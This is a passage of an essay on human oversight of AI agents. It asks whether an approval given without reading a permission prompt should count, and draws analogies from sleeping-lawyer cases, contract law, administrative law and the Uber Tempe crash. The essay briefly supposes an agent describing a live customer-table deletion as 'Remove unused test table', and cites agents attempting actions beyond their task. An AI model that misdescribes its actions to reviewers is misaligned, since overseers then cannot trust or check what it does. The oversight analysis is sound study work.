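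Attentive reviewers can also fail to protect the person affected if they have other priorities. In a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's advice than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which demanded repayment of welfare benefits, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy, according to the EDPS.

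The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This standard is useful for judging a whole review process, but it can't be used to decide whether one approval counted. If the agent was right to reject an applicant, a careful recruiter would also have approved the rejection, so the review would not have improved the decision. The legal tests work better for single decisions because they are based on what the reviewer considered, although it is harder to prove that they were met.

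Its most practical proposal is a "presumption of automation by default". Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone, and build its oversight accordingly. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove heavy reliance. Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases, for instance, and the EDPS says only that this raises questions about how independent their judgment was. But a deployer that wrongly presumes automation mostly just adds some unnecessary safeguards, whereas wrongly presuming that reviewers are paying attention can harm the people it makes decisions about.

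### When an agent's action becomes a decision about a person

An agent's command falls under the rules on automated decisions when it carries out a significant decision about someone, such as freezing a bank account or rejecting an applicant. The ICO uses "decision" broadly to mean a conclusion that is reached after some analysis and may influence actions or engage a person's rights. It excludes cases where a machine applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

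A standing permission rule could therefore count as a human decision if it leaves the agent nothing to evaluate, as with "Refuse applications that arrive after Friday." A rule like "Refuse unsuitable applicants" leaves the agent to work out who is unsuitable, so the person who wrote it has no meaningful involvement in any particular rejection, however much thought they put into the rule. For the same reason, the ICO doesn't count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement.

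Agents also take many steps to reach one outcome. In October 2026, the ICO asked for evidence about agents and set out its current expectations. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), organisations must assess the whole workflow, and human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful involvement. The ICO also expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened if an agent behaves unexpectedly. An ICO director says in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) that guidance on agents will follow in spring 2027.

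This is a serious problem for ordinary permission prompts. Suppose the recruiter's agent reads the applications, scores them, chooses 40 people to reject and writes the emails, all without needing permission. The program then asks for approval to send the 40 emails, and the recruiter reads the prompt carefully, checks that the command is safe and approves it. The recruiter was attentive, but only to whether the command was safe, because the prompt didn't include any reasons why these 40 people were unsuitable. For the approval to count as meaningful involvement in each rejection, the employer would have to show the recruiter each application and the agent's reasons before the emails go out, and allow enough time to disagree.

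## Presumed prejudice when a legal safeguard was absent

Laws on automated decisions can treat an approval given without reading the request as no human involvement, but they mostly leave the resulting decision in force. American criminal courts sometimes go further and throw out a conviction because the defendant's lawyer slept through much of the trial, without asking whether a lawyer who stayed awake would have won. Under this rule, called presumed prejudice, the court assumes that the missing safeguard did harm, so nobody has to prove it. If the same rule applied to AI agents, an inattentive approval would be void even if the approved action was sensible.

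### The ordinary rule and its exception

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to a lawyer's help. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defendant who claims that a lawyer's poor work violated this right must show that the work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness. The defendant must also show a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. That probability can be less than 50%, but it must be large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

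A judge may consider the second requirement first. If better work wouldn't have changed the verdict, the judge can reject the claim without deciding whether the lawyer did a bad job. *Dreaming of Effective Assistance*, an article in the Temple Law Review, reports that most claims fail because defendants can't prove that their lawyer's errors harmed them.

An investigator could judge approvals the same way, by asking whether an attentive reviewer might well have refused the action. An attentive reviewer would be unlikely to refuse a harmless test run, so in that case it makes no difference whether the actual reviewer read the approval prompt.

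The Court decided *United States v. Cronic* (1984) on the same day. A trial court had appointed a young property lawyer, who had never taken part in a jury trial, to defend a man accused of a $9.4 million cheque fraud. The lawyer had 25 days to prepare, although the government had spent over four and a half years investigating. The defendant received a 25-year sentence. An appeals court reversed the conviction because of these circumstances, without identifying any mistake by the lawyer. The Supreme Court disagreed because that approach would overturn a conviction even if the lawyer's work had been flawless.

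But the Court also recognised that harm is sometimes so likely that proving it isn't worth the cost. It described three such situations:

- The defendant had no lawyer at a critical stage of the trial.
- The lawyer entirely failed to test the prosecution's case.
- Even a fully competent lawyer would have been very unlikely to provide effective help in the circumstances.

Cronic's own case fit none of these situations, and the same reasoning would apply to many overworked reviewers. A developer who answers a prompt every minute works under poor conditions, but that doesn't show that any particular approval was bad. The responsibility vacuum that Romanchuk and Bondar describe is closer to the third situation, because nobody could verify so many actions in the time available.

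The Court later confirmed that the exception is narrow. In *Bell v. Cone* (2002), a Tennessee death penalty case, the defence lawyer presented no mitigating evidence at the sentencing hearing and waived closing argument. Chief Justice Rehnquist applied the ordinary Strickland test to these failures. According to LexPlug's *Bell v. Cone Case Brief*, courts presume prejudice only when the lawyer's failure is complete, not when a defendant complains of specific errors.

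### Five sleeping lawyers

Earlier in 1984, a federal appeals court had ruled in the case of Eddie Javor, whose lawyer dozed through a substantial part of a two-week heroin trial in 1965. The trial judge noticed the lawyer sleeping, and other lawyers nudged and kicked him awake. A magistrate who investigated found that Javor had been without a lawyer's help for a substantial part of the trial. The same magistrate later studied the transcript and found vigorous cross-examination, appropriate objections and an adequate defence.

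Judge Ferguson wrote in *Javor v. United States* (1984) that the transcript couldn't settle the matter because it only recorded what the lawyer did while awake, and the harm came from what he failed to do while asleep. The court therefore presumed prejudice and ruled for Javor. Judge Anderson dissented, noting that the magistrate had cited almost 50 passages to support his finding that the defence was adequate, and had also found that the lawyer dozed only when the evidence didn't concern Javor. Anderson added that Javor had chosen the lawyer himself and never complained to the judge during the trial.

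Dale Tippins's lawyer slept on every day of a 1986 cocaine trial that included 12 days of evidence. The trial judge said so, and had once stopped the trial to wake him. The court reporter heard snoring, and a juror estimated that the lawyer slept through about 65% of a key informant's testimony. The judge still had "no doubt" that the trial was fair.

In *Tippins v. Walker* (1996), Judge Jacobs rejected that view, and the appeals court upheld an order in Tippins's favour. Jacobs found it unhelpful to ask whether a lawyer slept through a "substantial" part of a trial, because the word could refer to the length of the sleep, the share of the trial missed or the importance of what was missed. He asked instead whether the lawyer was repeatedly unconscious while the client's interests were at stake.

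Calvin Burdine was sentenced to death in 1984 after a Texas murder trial that took 12 hours and 51 minutes before the jury. Three jurors and the deputy clerk later testified that his lawyer repeatedly dozed or slept while the prosecutor questioned witnesses. One juror recalled this happening as many as ten times, once for at least ten minutes. The judge, the prosecutor and another juror hadn't noticed, and the lawyer said he closed his eyes to concentrate. Texas eventually conceded that the lawyer had slept, but argued that nobody could say what he had missed.

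Judge Benavides, in *Burdine v. Johnson* (2001), replied that this would force a defendant to prove harm before a court could presume it. The court ruled for Burdine nine to five, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ruling on Sleeping Lawyer* (2001). It threw out his conviction but left Texas free to try him again, and it declined to presume prejudice in every case where a lawyer dozes.

In *Muniz v. Smith* (2011), Judge Siler refused to presume prejudice because he concluded that the defense lawyer had slept only briefly. A juror swore in an affidavit that Joseph Muniz's lawyer fell asleep while the prosecutor was cross-examining Muniz about a shooting. Siler inferred that the nap was brief because the whole cross-examination filled 26 pages of transcript and the lawyer was awake to object near the end. He accepted that sleeping was deficient work, and that an alert lawyer could presumably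 have stopped some improper questions. But Muniz lost because the other evidence against him was overwhelming, including his mother's testimony that he had confessed to her.

The federal court could overturn this state conviction only if the state court's decision was contrary to clearly established federal law, applied that law unreasonably, or relied on an unreasonable view of the facts. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Sixth Amendment — Ineffective Assistance of Counsel* (2012), therefore describes the federal court as holding that the nap didn't "clearly" violate the Sixth Amendment.

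Nicholas Ragin was tried in 2006 with three other defendants for his part in prostitution and drug rings, and received a 30-year sentence. A juror testified that Ragin's lawyer slept almost every day, morning and evening, for at least 30 minutes at a time. Other witnesses, including a government agent, had seen the lawyer asleep or nodding off once or twice. The lawyer couldn't remember whether he had slept. The trial judge disbelieved the juror, found that the lawyer had slept at most once or twice, and denied relief.

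In *United States v. Ragin* (2016), Judge Gregory reversed that decision. The juror had sat directly opposite the lawyer, while the other witnesses were mostly looking elsewhere and may each have seen different naps. Gregory declined to define "substantial" for all cases, but told courts to consider how long the lawyer slept, what proportion of the trial he missed and how significant that part was. The trial judge had also said that the strength of the evidence against Ragin would have overcome any presumption of prejudice. Gregory called this a legal error, because once a court presumes prejudice in such a case, the government can't defeat the presumption by showing that the defendant would have been convicted anyway.

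Courts are less willing to presume prejudice if a second lawyer stayed awake. ABA Journal's *Sleeping lead lawyer doesn't justify overturning capital conviction, federal judge rules* describes the case of George McFarland, a Texas death row prisoner. His main lawyer's sleep was frequent and undisputed, but a worried judge had appointed another lawyer, so McFarland was never completely without counsel. The question is still open. In July 2026 another Texas death row prisoner, whose lead lawyer had allegedly slept while co-counsel was present, appealed to the Supreme Court for more time to file a petition. He said in *Alvarez v. Guerrero Application for Extension to File Petition* (2026) that a ruling against him conflicted with the sleeping-lawyer decisions of four appeals courts.

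### Errors that require no proof of harm

Gregory treated the sleep in Ragin's case as a structural error, one that affects the framework of the trial. A conviction can survive most other errors if they were harmless. In Weaver v. Massachusetts (2017), the Supreme Court gave three reasons for treating an error as structural. Some rights protect an interest other than a correct verdict, such as a defendant's freedom to conduct their own defence even if they do it badly. Some errors have effects that are too hard to measure. Others always make a trial fundamentally unfair. More than one reason can apply to the same error, and no single reason is required.

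The defendant in Weaver still lost. Court officers had kept the public out of an overcrowded courtroom for two days of jury selection, which is a structural error, but his lawyer didn't object. If the lawyer had objected at trial and raised the issue on direct appeal, the defendant would generally have been entitled to a new trial without proving harm. Because he first complained years later, by claiming his lawyer was incompetent, the Court required him to show prejudice. It reasoned that a judge can often correct an error immediately if someone objects, whereas reopening an old case costs more and evidence may have been lost.

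In Cesan v The Queen (2008), the High Court of Australia ordered a new trial for two men convicted of a drug conspiracy because the trial judge had repeatedly fallen asleep and sometimes snored. An appeal court in New South Wales had upheld the convictions.

A judge in some ways resembles a reviewer more than a defence lawyer does, because a judge isn't supposed to take sides. But the High Court relied only partly on the judge's inattention. Several of its members emphasised that his sleeping had distracted the jury from the evidence, and an inattentive reviewer working alone doesn't distract anyone else. Chief Justice French put more weight on the judge's failure to supervise the trial, which is closer to the American reasoning.

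### The argument applied to approvals

None of these courts was thinking about AI agents. But we can adapt their reasoning into an argument for setting aside inattentive approvals:

1. The safeguard at an approval gate consists in a person's active attention.
2. A person who isn't paying attention is as good as absent.
3. Nobody can reconstruct what difference the person's attention would have made.
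4. So we should presume that the lapse did harm, and set the approval aside.

Each step is true of some approvals, but few approvals satisfy all four.

### Whether attention is the whole safeguard

Almost everything a lawyer contributes during a trial requires attention, because a sleeping lawyer can't object, cross-examine witnesses or advise the client. An approval that serves as a check also requires the reviewer's attention. But an approval may also give permission, and the developer in the invented case may already have given permission that morning. Failing to read the later prompt wouldn't cancel that permission.

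The first premise also depends on whom the reviewer is protecting. In the sleeping-lawyer cases, the right belonged to the client, who needed the lawyer's help. A developer who approves changes to their own files fills both roles and has nobody else to complain about. When customers' records are at stake, the customers are more like the client. Their complaint is also stronger than Javor's, because they didn't choose the reviewer and had no chance to get the reviewer's attention.

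This distinction matters because people could abuse a rule that voids inattentive approvals. Jacobs quoted an earlier judge's worry that unscrupulous lawyers could use their own sleep as a "delayed-trigger weapon", to be revealed only if the trial went badly. He thought trial judges could usually detect this. It would be much harder to detect at an approval gate, because anyone can claim afterwards that they weren't looking. If reviewers could void their own approvals, they would have an excuse for every bad outcome. So even if the rule were otherwise sound, it should protect the people who depended on the check rather than the person who failed to do it.

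### Whether an inattentive reviewer is absent

The second premise fits unconscious people better than distracted ones. In Burdine's case, Texas argued that courts couldn't distinguish a sleeping lawyer from one with another impairment. Benavides answered that even a drunk lawyer exercises some judgement, however poor, while an unconscious one exercises none. Courts have generally required proof of harm when a lawyer was drunk, using drugs or mentally ill.

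A reviewer who presses a key is awake, and tiredness, habituation and trust in the agent usually weaken a reviewer's judgement without removing it. After 50 or more prompts, Anthropic's testers still refused about 5% of dangerous commands, which is terrible but slightly better than having no reviewer. Under Benavides's distinction, most of these lapses are like the drunk lawyer's, and somebody would have to prove that they affected the outcome.

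A person can answer without having paid attention. Benavides noted that Burdine's lawyer sometimes responded in court because someone had woken him by speaking to him, so a reply in the transcript didn't prove that he had been listening. Similarly, a reviewer's keypress shows only that they noticed a prompt.

*Dreaming of Effective Assistance* proposes a test for presuming prejudice when a lawyer was "categorically non-functional". The equivalent reviewer would be awake but would have approved the prompt whatever it contained, and so would contribute no more to the check than if they had been absent.

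An absent reviewer would be safer than an inattentive one, because an unanswered prompt leaves the agent paused, whereas a trial can continue while a lawyer sleeps. For the purpose of checking the action, treating an inattentive approval as no answer would therefore make the agent wait, as it normally does until someone responds. This is a good argument for asking for approval again if someone discovers the lapse before the action has run.

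The cases on brief sleep raise the question of how much inattention is enough to presume prejudice. Jacobs accepted that consciousness and sleep form a continuum and that everyone gets drowsy during a working day. He also accepted that a lawyer could miss long stretches of evidence about uncontested matters without consequence. Courts can overlook a short nap because a verdict usually rests on the trial as a whole.

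Each of an agent's actions, by contrast, rests on its own approval. If the developer had read 179 of the 180 prompts carefully but not the one about the deletion, they would have been attentive for over 99% of the session and still failed to check the action that mattered most. A developer who ignored every test run but studied the deletion would have done the important part of the job. So an investigator should look at one approval at a time. Of the three factors in Ragin, the length of the lapse and the proportion missed are then of little use, but the significance of what the reviewer missed still matters.

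Inattention to a single prompt is much harder to prove than sleep in a courtroom. Judges, jurors and clerks can see a lawyer sleeping, and even they can disagree about whether it happened. In one later case, the Ninth Circuit described a trial judge who had sat 20 feet from a lawyer accused of sleeping and doubted that the lawyer had slept at all. Usually nobody is watching a developer, and a lapse of 1.5 seconds leaves at most a timestamp, which could be interpreted in very different ways under the earlier mixture model.

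### Whether the effect can be reconstructed

The third premise is much weaker for approvals than for trials. A defence lawyer can choose among many questions, objections and strategies, and each choice may change what happens next. Jacobs said a court trying to identify the harm caused by a lawyer's sleeping might have to engage in "unguided speculation". A reviewer at a permission prompt mainly chooses between yes and no, and if the log contains the exact prompt, an investigator can show it to somebody else.

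Suppose the company wants to know whether an attentive reviewer would have refused the deletion. It could:

1. recover the command, the agent's description and whatever the developer could have known at the time;
2. place the prompt among ordinary ones, so that it doesn't stand out;
3. show them to rested reviewers who have similar skills and don't know what happened;
4. count how many refuse the deletion.

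If most of the attentive reviewers refuse the deletion, the lapse probably mattered. If they all approve it, the conclusion depends on how many there were. Even if 45% of attentive reviewers would refuse, five in a row would approve about 5% of the time, so five approvals don't rule out a reasonable probability that an attentive reviewer would have refused. As with planted errors, we would need 29 approvals in a row to be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of attentive reviewers would refuse.

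This would be far too much work for every test run, but a company that has lost a customer table could justify it. For a routine command, one new review is usually enough.

The third step helps protect the reviewers from hindsight. But a second review can still mislead if the context has changed. The command may have run a script that someone has since edited, or the developer may have checked the table earlier in a way that left no record. The test also can't show what this developer would have done, only what similar people would do.

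Sometimes the prompt doesn't survive either, since Claude Code doesn't log the text of commands by default. If no other record exists, the third premise is true again and an investigator has to guess. But a deployer can usually choose to keep the prompts, while no court reporter can record the objection a sleeping lawyer would have made. A deployer that chose not to keep them has little basis for complaining that nobody can prove the lapse did harm.

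### Whether to presume harm

In Strickland, the Supreme Court gave practical reasons for presuming prejudice when a defendant had no lawyer. Harm is very likely, and the problem is easy to identify and easy for the government to prevent. The table applies these reasons, and those from Weaver, to an approval given without reading the request.

| Reason for presuming harm | Lawyer asleep for much of a trial | Unread approval |
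|---|---|---|
| Harm is likely | Yes | Rarely, since most actions are safe |
| The lapse is easy to identify | Usually, because others are present | No |
| The lapse is easy to prevent | Fairly, because the judge can intervene | Partly, because the deployer controls the number of prompts |
| The effect is hard to measure | Yes | Only if the prompt or its context is lost |
| The safeguard protects more than the result | Arguably | Sometimes, when the decision is about a person |
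| Its absence is always unfair | Yes, on the courts' reasoning | No |

The first row is the biggest problem for the argument. If 1 in 1,000 commands is harmful and an attentive reviewer would catch 80% of those, reading the prompt would have changed the result for only 1 in 1,250 unread approvals. Even if one in ten deletions of live tables is a mistake, attention would have prevented only 8% of all such deletions. That rate justifies rechecking an unread deletion, but presuming that it did harm would be wrong at least nine times in ten.

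It is easier to defend a narrower presumption that, when we know an action did harm, an attentive reviewer would have stopped it. If attentive reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions, this presumption would be right four times in five. But they would catch far fewer harmful actions hidden behind opaque commands such as `python3 setup.py`, so the presumption should apply only if the approval prompt could have revealed the danger.

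Another objection is that a criminal defendant has a constitutional right to a lawyer, and the state is trying to take away their freedom. Courts accept the burden of a new trial partly for that reason. When a deployer installs an approval gate to protect its own database, no one has a constitutional right to an attentive reviewer. Customers may have other rights, such as those under a contract or privacy law, but those have their own tests and remedies.

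Job applicants have a better claim to a presumption of prejudice. Under the GDPR, a rejection that no recruiter read can be unlawful even if a careful recruiter would also have rejected the applicant. The rule arguably protects an interest in having a person consider the case, as well as in the correct result. This resembles the first reason in Weaver. But the GDPR doesn't make the decision void, so the analogy supports a fresh review more clearly than an automatic reversal.

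A court that sets aside a conviction can order a new trial, and Texas could have tried Burdine again. A company can also repeat a review, but that may not help if the command has already run.

Setting aside an approval can still be useful after the damage is done. Javor had already served his sentence when he won, but the court considered his case because a conviction has lasting consequences. An approval does too, since the company may present it to a customer as proof that somebody checked the deletion, or the agent's classifier may treat it as permission for similar deletions. If nobody read the prompt, the company should stop using the approval for either purpose.

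### The deletion at the 140th prompt

In the invented case, the first premise holds to the extent that customers needed someone to check the deletion, but it does not hold if the question is whether the developer had permitted it that morning.

The second premise is uncertain because the developer may have recognised the table's name. If an investigator establishes that the developer would have pressed "yes" whatever the prompt contained, then nobody checked the deletion, even if the developer read the other prompts carefully. No classifier or colleague reviewed the command either, so there was no equivalent of McFarland's second lawyer.

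The third premise fails because the employer had switched on every optional log. The company has the exact command and can show it to fresh reviewers, along with whatever the developer knew about the table. If the table was obsolete and nobody lost anything, there is no harm to presume. Under Gregory's approach in Ragin, the company couldn't use that fact in its defence. That approach makes sense for a criminal conviction but would be excessive here.

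If the table was live and several of the fresh reviewers refuse the deletion, the company has direct evidence that an attentive reviewer could have saved the table. That would satisfy something like the Strickland test, so the company wouldn't need a presumption of prejudice. If the reviewers all approve, the problem was probably the prompt or the knowledge it required, and voiding the developer's approval for inattention would address the wrong problem.

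The answer would be different if the employer had kept only a timestamp and the developer's "accept". Nobody could repeat the review, so the employer would have no good basis for claiming that an attentive person would also have approved the deletion. If the employer had also sent the developer 180 prompts in three hours, it would be reasonable to presume in the customers' favour that a proper check would have prevented the loss.

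## Reasons to treat a recorded approval as valid, and who answers for it

Courts sometimes uphold decisions made by people who weren't paying attention. They enforce contracts the signer never read, and the US Supreme Court let a verdict stand despite sworn claims that jurors drank and took drugs during the trial. Judges have practical reasons for this, since few decisions would be final if anyone could reopen them by showing that somebody hadn't paid attention. Anyone who wants to void inattentive approvals of AI actions has to explain why those reasons don't apply.

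### The presumption that officials did their duty

American courts assume that public officials do their jobs, which is known as the presumption of regularity. Kranz (2025) explains in *When Government Gets It Right* that courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of how and why it reached a decision and which documents it relied on. People who challenge a decision can rebut this presumption, but they need clear evidence.

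The presumption can fill large gaps in the evidence. In a dispute over a former soldier's insurance, the agreed facts didn't show whether anyone had told him at his discharge in 1919 where to send his premiums. The Sixth Circuit (1933), a federal appeals court, concluded that he had undoubtedly received the notice, because regulations required officials to give it. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), a case about patents seized from wartime enemies, the U.S. Supreme Court presumed that the President knew the material facts when he made an order.

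If the presumption applied to an approval gate, an "accept" in the log would be enough to prove that the reviewer had considered the action, unless someone showed otherwise. An organisation could then rely on thousands of routine approvals without having to defend each one.

But the presumption depends on officials usually doing what they should, and judges can withdraw it. In September 2025, the online law journal Just Security counted over 35 cases in which courts had distrusted information from the federal government (*The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation*). By March 2026 it had found 90.

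Reviewers of AI actions have a weaker claim than officials to be presumed diligent, because Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. It is fair to presume from a log entry that the reviewer pressed the key and had the authority to do so. But presuming that they also looked for problems would contradict the best available evidence, unless the deployer can show, for instance by planting errors, that its own reviewers usually catch problems.

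### The Secretary who dipped into the record

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of an official accused of signing without reading. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for the agencies that bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. A statute allowed this only after a "full hearing". The agencies claimed he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him.

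The Secretary's order stated that he had given careful consideration to the entire record. Chief Justice Hughes refused to treat that statement as conclusive, because an official could then evade the statute by claiming to have obeyed it. "The one who decides must hear," he wrote. Staff could sift and analyse the evidence, but the order was void unless the Secretary had weighed that evidence himself.

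*Morgan v. United States* returned to the Court in 1938, after the Secretary had testified. The record included about 10,000 pages of testimony, and he had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He had also read the agencies' written arguments at home and discussed the proposed findings with his staff. Hughes assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough, and said that courts shouldn't probe an official's mental processes if he gave the hearing the law required. The Court still struck down the order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them.

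The Secretary then set fees for the disputed period again, and the agencies questioned him at length in court about how he had studied the record. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter upheld the new order and said that this questioning should never have happened. He reasoned that nobody may examine a judge that way, and that an official who decides cases deserves the same respect. Justice Roberts dissented, pointing out that the new order kept the old rates exactly, and nearly every cost finding to the fourth decimal place, although conditions had changed.

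Together, these decisions allow a court to ask whether an official considered the evidence at all, but not how well. Even the first question is hard to answer, because the 1941 decision discourages courts from questioning the official, who is usually the best witness. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court required a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before anyone could question officials who had made formal findings.

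The 1936 rule fits a recruiter who decides on job applications better than a developer who approves commands. Hughes distinguished decisions based on evidence about particular parties from ordinary administration, and deleting an obsolete table is much closer to ordinary administration. He also allowed officials to rely on staff work, which suggests a recruiter could rely partly on an agent's summary. But the Secretary had read the written arguments of the people his order would affect, whereas a typical permission prompt contains only the agent's side.

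### Signatures on unread contracts

In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner bought a cigarette machine that soon stopped working properly. She had signed the order form without reading it, and a clause in small print excluded any warranty that the form didn't state. Lord Justice Scrutton held that, unless there was fraud or misrepresentation, her signature bound her whether or not she had read the form. American courts have a similar rule called the duty to read.

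The rule helps the other party to the deal, who can see a signature but not what the signer read. It also gives signers a reason to read, or at least to consider the risk of not reading.

The exceptions matter just as much for approvals. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a shop assistant told a customer that a form excluded liability only for damage to the beads and sequins on her wedding dress. The form excluded liability for all damage, and the dress came back stained. The court didn't let the cleaners rely on the form, even though the assistant hadn't meant to deceive anyone. An agent that describes the deletion of a live customer table as "Remove unused test table" creates the same problem, whatever caused the wrong description.

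A signer can also avoid being bound if the document was fundamentally different from what they thought they were signing, but English courts seldom accept this defence and refuse it to people who were careless. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow whose glasses were broken signed her house over to the wrong person, and the House of Lords held her to it. A reviewer who approved an action without looking at it would be unlikely to succeed with this defence.

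Some courts are more lenient with people who sign without reading if the other party knew it. In *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning* (1978), a customer hurriedly signed a car rental form at an airport in front of a clerk who could see that he hadn't read it. The Ontario Court of Appeal refused to enforce a harsh term on the back because the company hadn't pointed it out and had no good reason to believe he had agreed to it. A deployer that receives an approval every two seconds is in much the same position as the clerk, because it can hardly claim to have believed that the reviewer was reading.

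### A jury that drank at lunch

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tanner v. United States* (1987) is the most extreme of these cases. After a federal jury in Florida convicted two men of fraud, two jurors contacted a defence lawyer unprompted. One reported that several jurors drank at lunch and slept through the afternoons. The other swore that seven jurors had been drinking, that four regularly smoked marijuana, and that two had used cocaine several times. He said the jury was on "one big party", but that he and the three men he drank with hadn't been drunk.

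The defendants asked for a hearing where the jurors could testify, and the Court refused by five votes to four. Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) generally bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations or mental processes to attack a verdict, except about outside influences. Justice O'Connor wrote that drink and drugs were no more an outside influence than a virus or a lack of sleep. Grant (2023), in *Holding Juries Accountable*, calls the decision a reasonable interpretation of the rule but a remarkable result, given how bad the alleged misconduct was.

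O'Connor admitted that investigating juries would expose some irresponsible verdicts, but she doubted that the jury system "could survive such efforts to perfect it". Losing parties would harass jurors, jurors would speak less freely, and complaints could arrive months after the case seemed over. She also pointed to other protections. Lawyers question jurors before the trial, everyone in court can watch them during it, jurors can report one another before the verdict, and witnesses who weren't on the jury can testify afterwards. The trial judge had twice told the lawyers to alert him if they saw inattentive jurors, and they hadn't raised the matter again.

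The Court left the right to a competent jury in place but refused to consider the best evidence of a violation. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the rule covered only deliberations, and that witnesses could verify jurors' drinking at lunch during the trial.

O'Connor's argument about other protections is hard to apply to an approval gate, because customers can't see the reviewer and often no one else can either. A deployer that wants people to accept its approvals as final would need to set up a substitute beforehand, such as a second reviewer for dangerous actions or regular tests with planted errors.

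### Testing the reasons on AI approvals

Finality matters for approvals partly because there are so many of them. In the earlier mixture model, 60% of approvals were inattentive. If a company collected 10,000 approvals a day and treated every inattentive one as void, it would have to recheck 6,000 actions a day. At three minutes each, that would take 300 hours, which is impractical. Later work may also depend on the approved action. Voiding the approval of a database migration after a month, for example, would cast doubt on everything built on the new structure.

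But finality doesn't justify leaving every approval alone. A standing permission rule stays in force until someone changes it, so a company can reconsider it without undoing anything. Reviewing one prompt again also takes far less work than holding a new trial. And a reviewer at a prompt usually decides alone, so there are usually no group deliberations to protect.

Reliance is a strong reason to treat an approval as valid when an outsider has acted on it. Suppose a company's agent proposes to order 500 chairs, an authorised employee approves the order unread, and the supplier delivers them. The supplier couldn't know how carefully the employee had read the prompt, so it should be paid, just as Graucob was. In the developer's case, the customers whose records disappear never saw the approval, and if they relied on anything, it was that somebody would check. Upholding the approval against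 them would protect nobody's reliance, and a contract between two parties doesn't normally take away a third party's rights.

The difficulty of proof is a reason to leave a single ambiguous approval alone, since a decision time of 1.5 seconds has several possible explanations, but it is a much weaker reason when the evidence is a pattern of behaviour. Frankfurter was protecting the Secretary, and O'Connor the jurors, from questions about their thinking. An investigator with good logs can establish, without questioning the recruiter, that nobody opened 150 of 180 applications. Marshall had this kind of verifiable conduct in mind, and checking it intrudes less on the recruiter's privacy than cross-examination would.

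People may also disown approvals that turn out badly, a danger familiar from the sleeping-lawyer cases. If a buyer could void its approval of an agent's steel purchase by claiming not to have read it, the buyer could keep the steel if the price rose and return it if the price fell. A deployer could similarly tell an injured customer that its employee's approval was careless and therefore not the company's act. Neither should be able to escape its own approvals, but the deployer can't use that rule as a defence against a customer who can show that nobody checked.

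The case for letting a recorded approval stand is strong when others have acted on it as permission, but weak when it is supposed to be evidence of a check. In *L'Estrange*, for example, the court held the café owner to the terms without pretending that she had read them.

### Why validity doesn't settle blame

If an approval is upheld, people may act on it, but who was at fault for any resulting harm is a separate question. An employee who approves an order for 500 chairs without reading it has bound the company, but the company may still have caused the mistake by sending the employee hundreds of approval prompts that morning.

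In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compared this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed. In her view, operators can end up with the blame because automation spreads control over many people and machines, while our ideas of responsibility still focus on the person nearest to the accident.

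An approval gate makes this easier because it produces a record with one person's name on it. The record usually doesn't include the people who decided how many prompts to show, how to word them and how quickly reviewers were expected to answer.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies ask of them. He argued that the policies then legitimise flawed systems by making them look safe enough to use, and let agencies and vendors shift accountability to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

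Anthropic's figures illustrate his worry about legitimacy. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions lets 86.4% through. If a company lets its agent attempt more dangerous actions because a person approves each one, the approval step does more harm than good once dangerous attempts rise by about 16%. A company that wouldn't otherwise give an agent access to its live database could easily exceed that.

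Green's conclusion doesn't count against every approval gate. The participants in Yan's experiment who answered every prompt refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, so some reviewers do a useful job. But Green's demand for evidence is fair, and few deployers seem to have measured their reviewers' catch rates.

### The death in Tempe

The best-known example of divided blame is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if anything went wrong.

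Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise jaywalkers, and for the next 4.1 seconds it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It first warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as it takes a person to react. She had been looking down since six seconds before the crash, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

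The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one some months earlier, and it rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras it had pointed at its operators. The investigators described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

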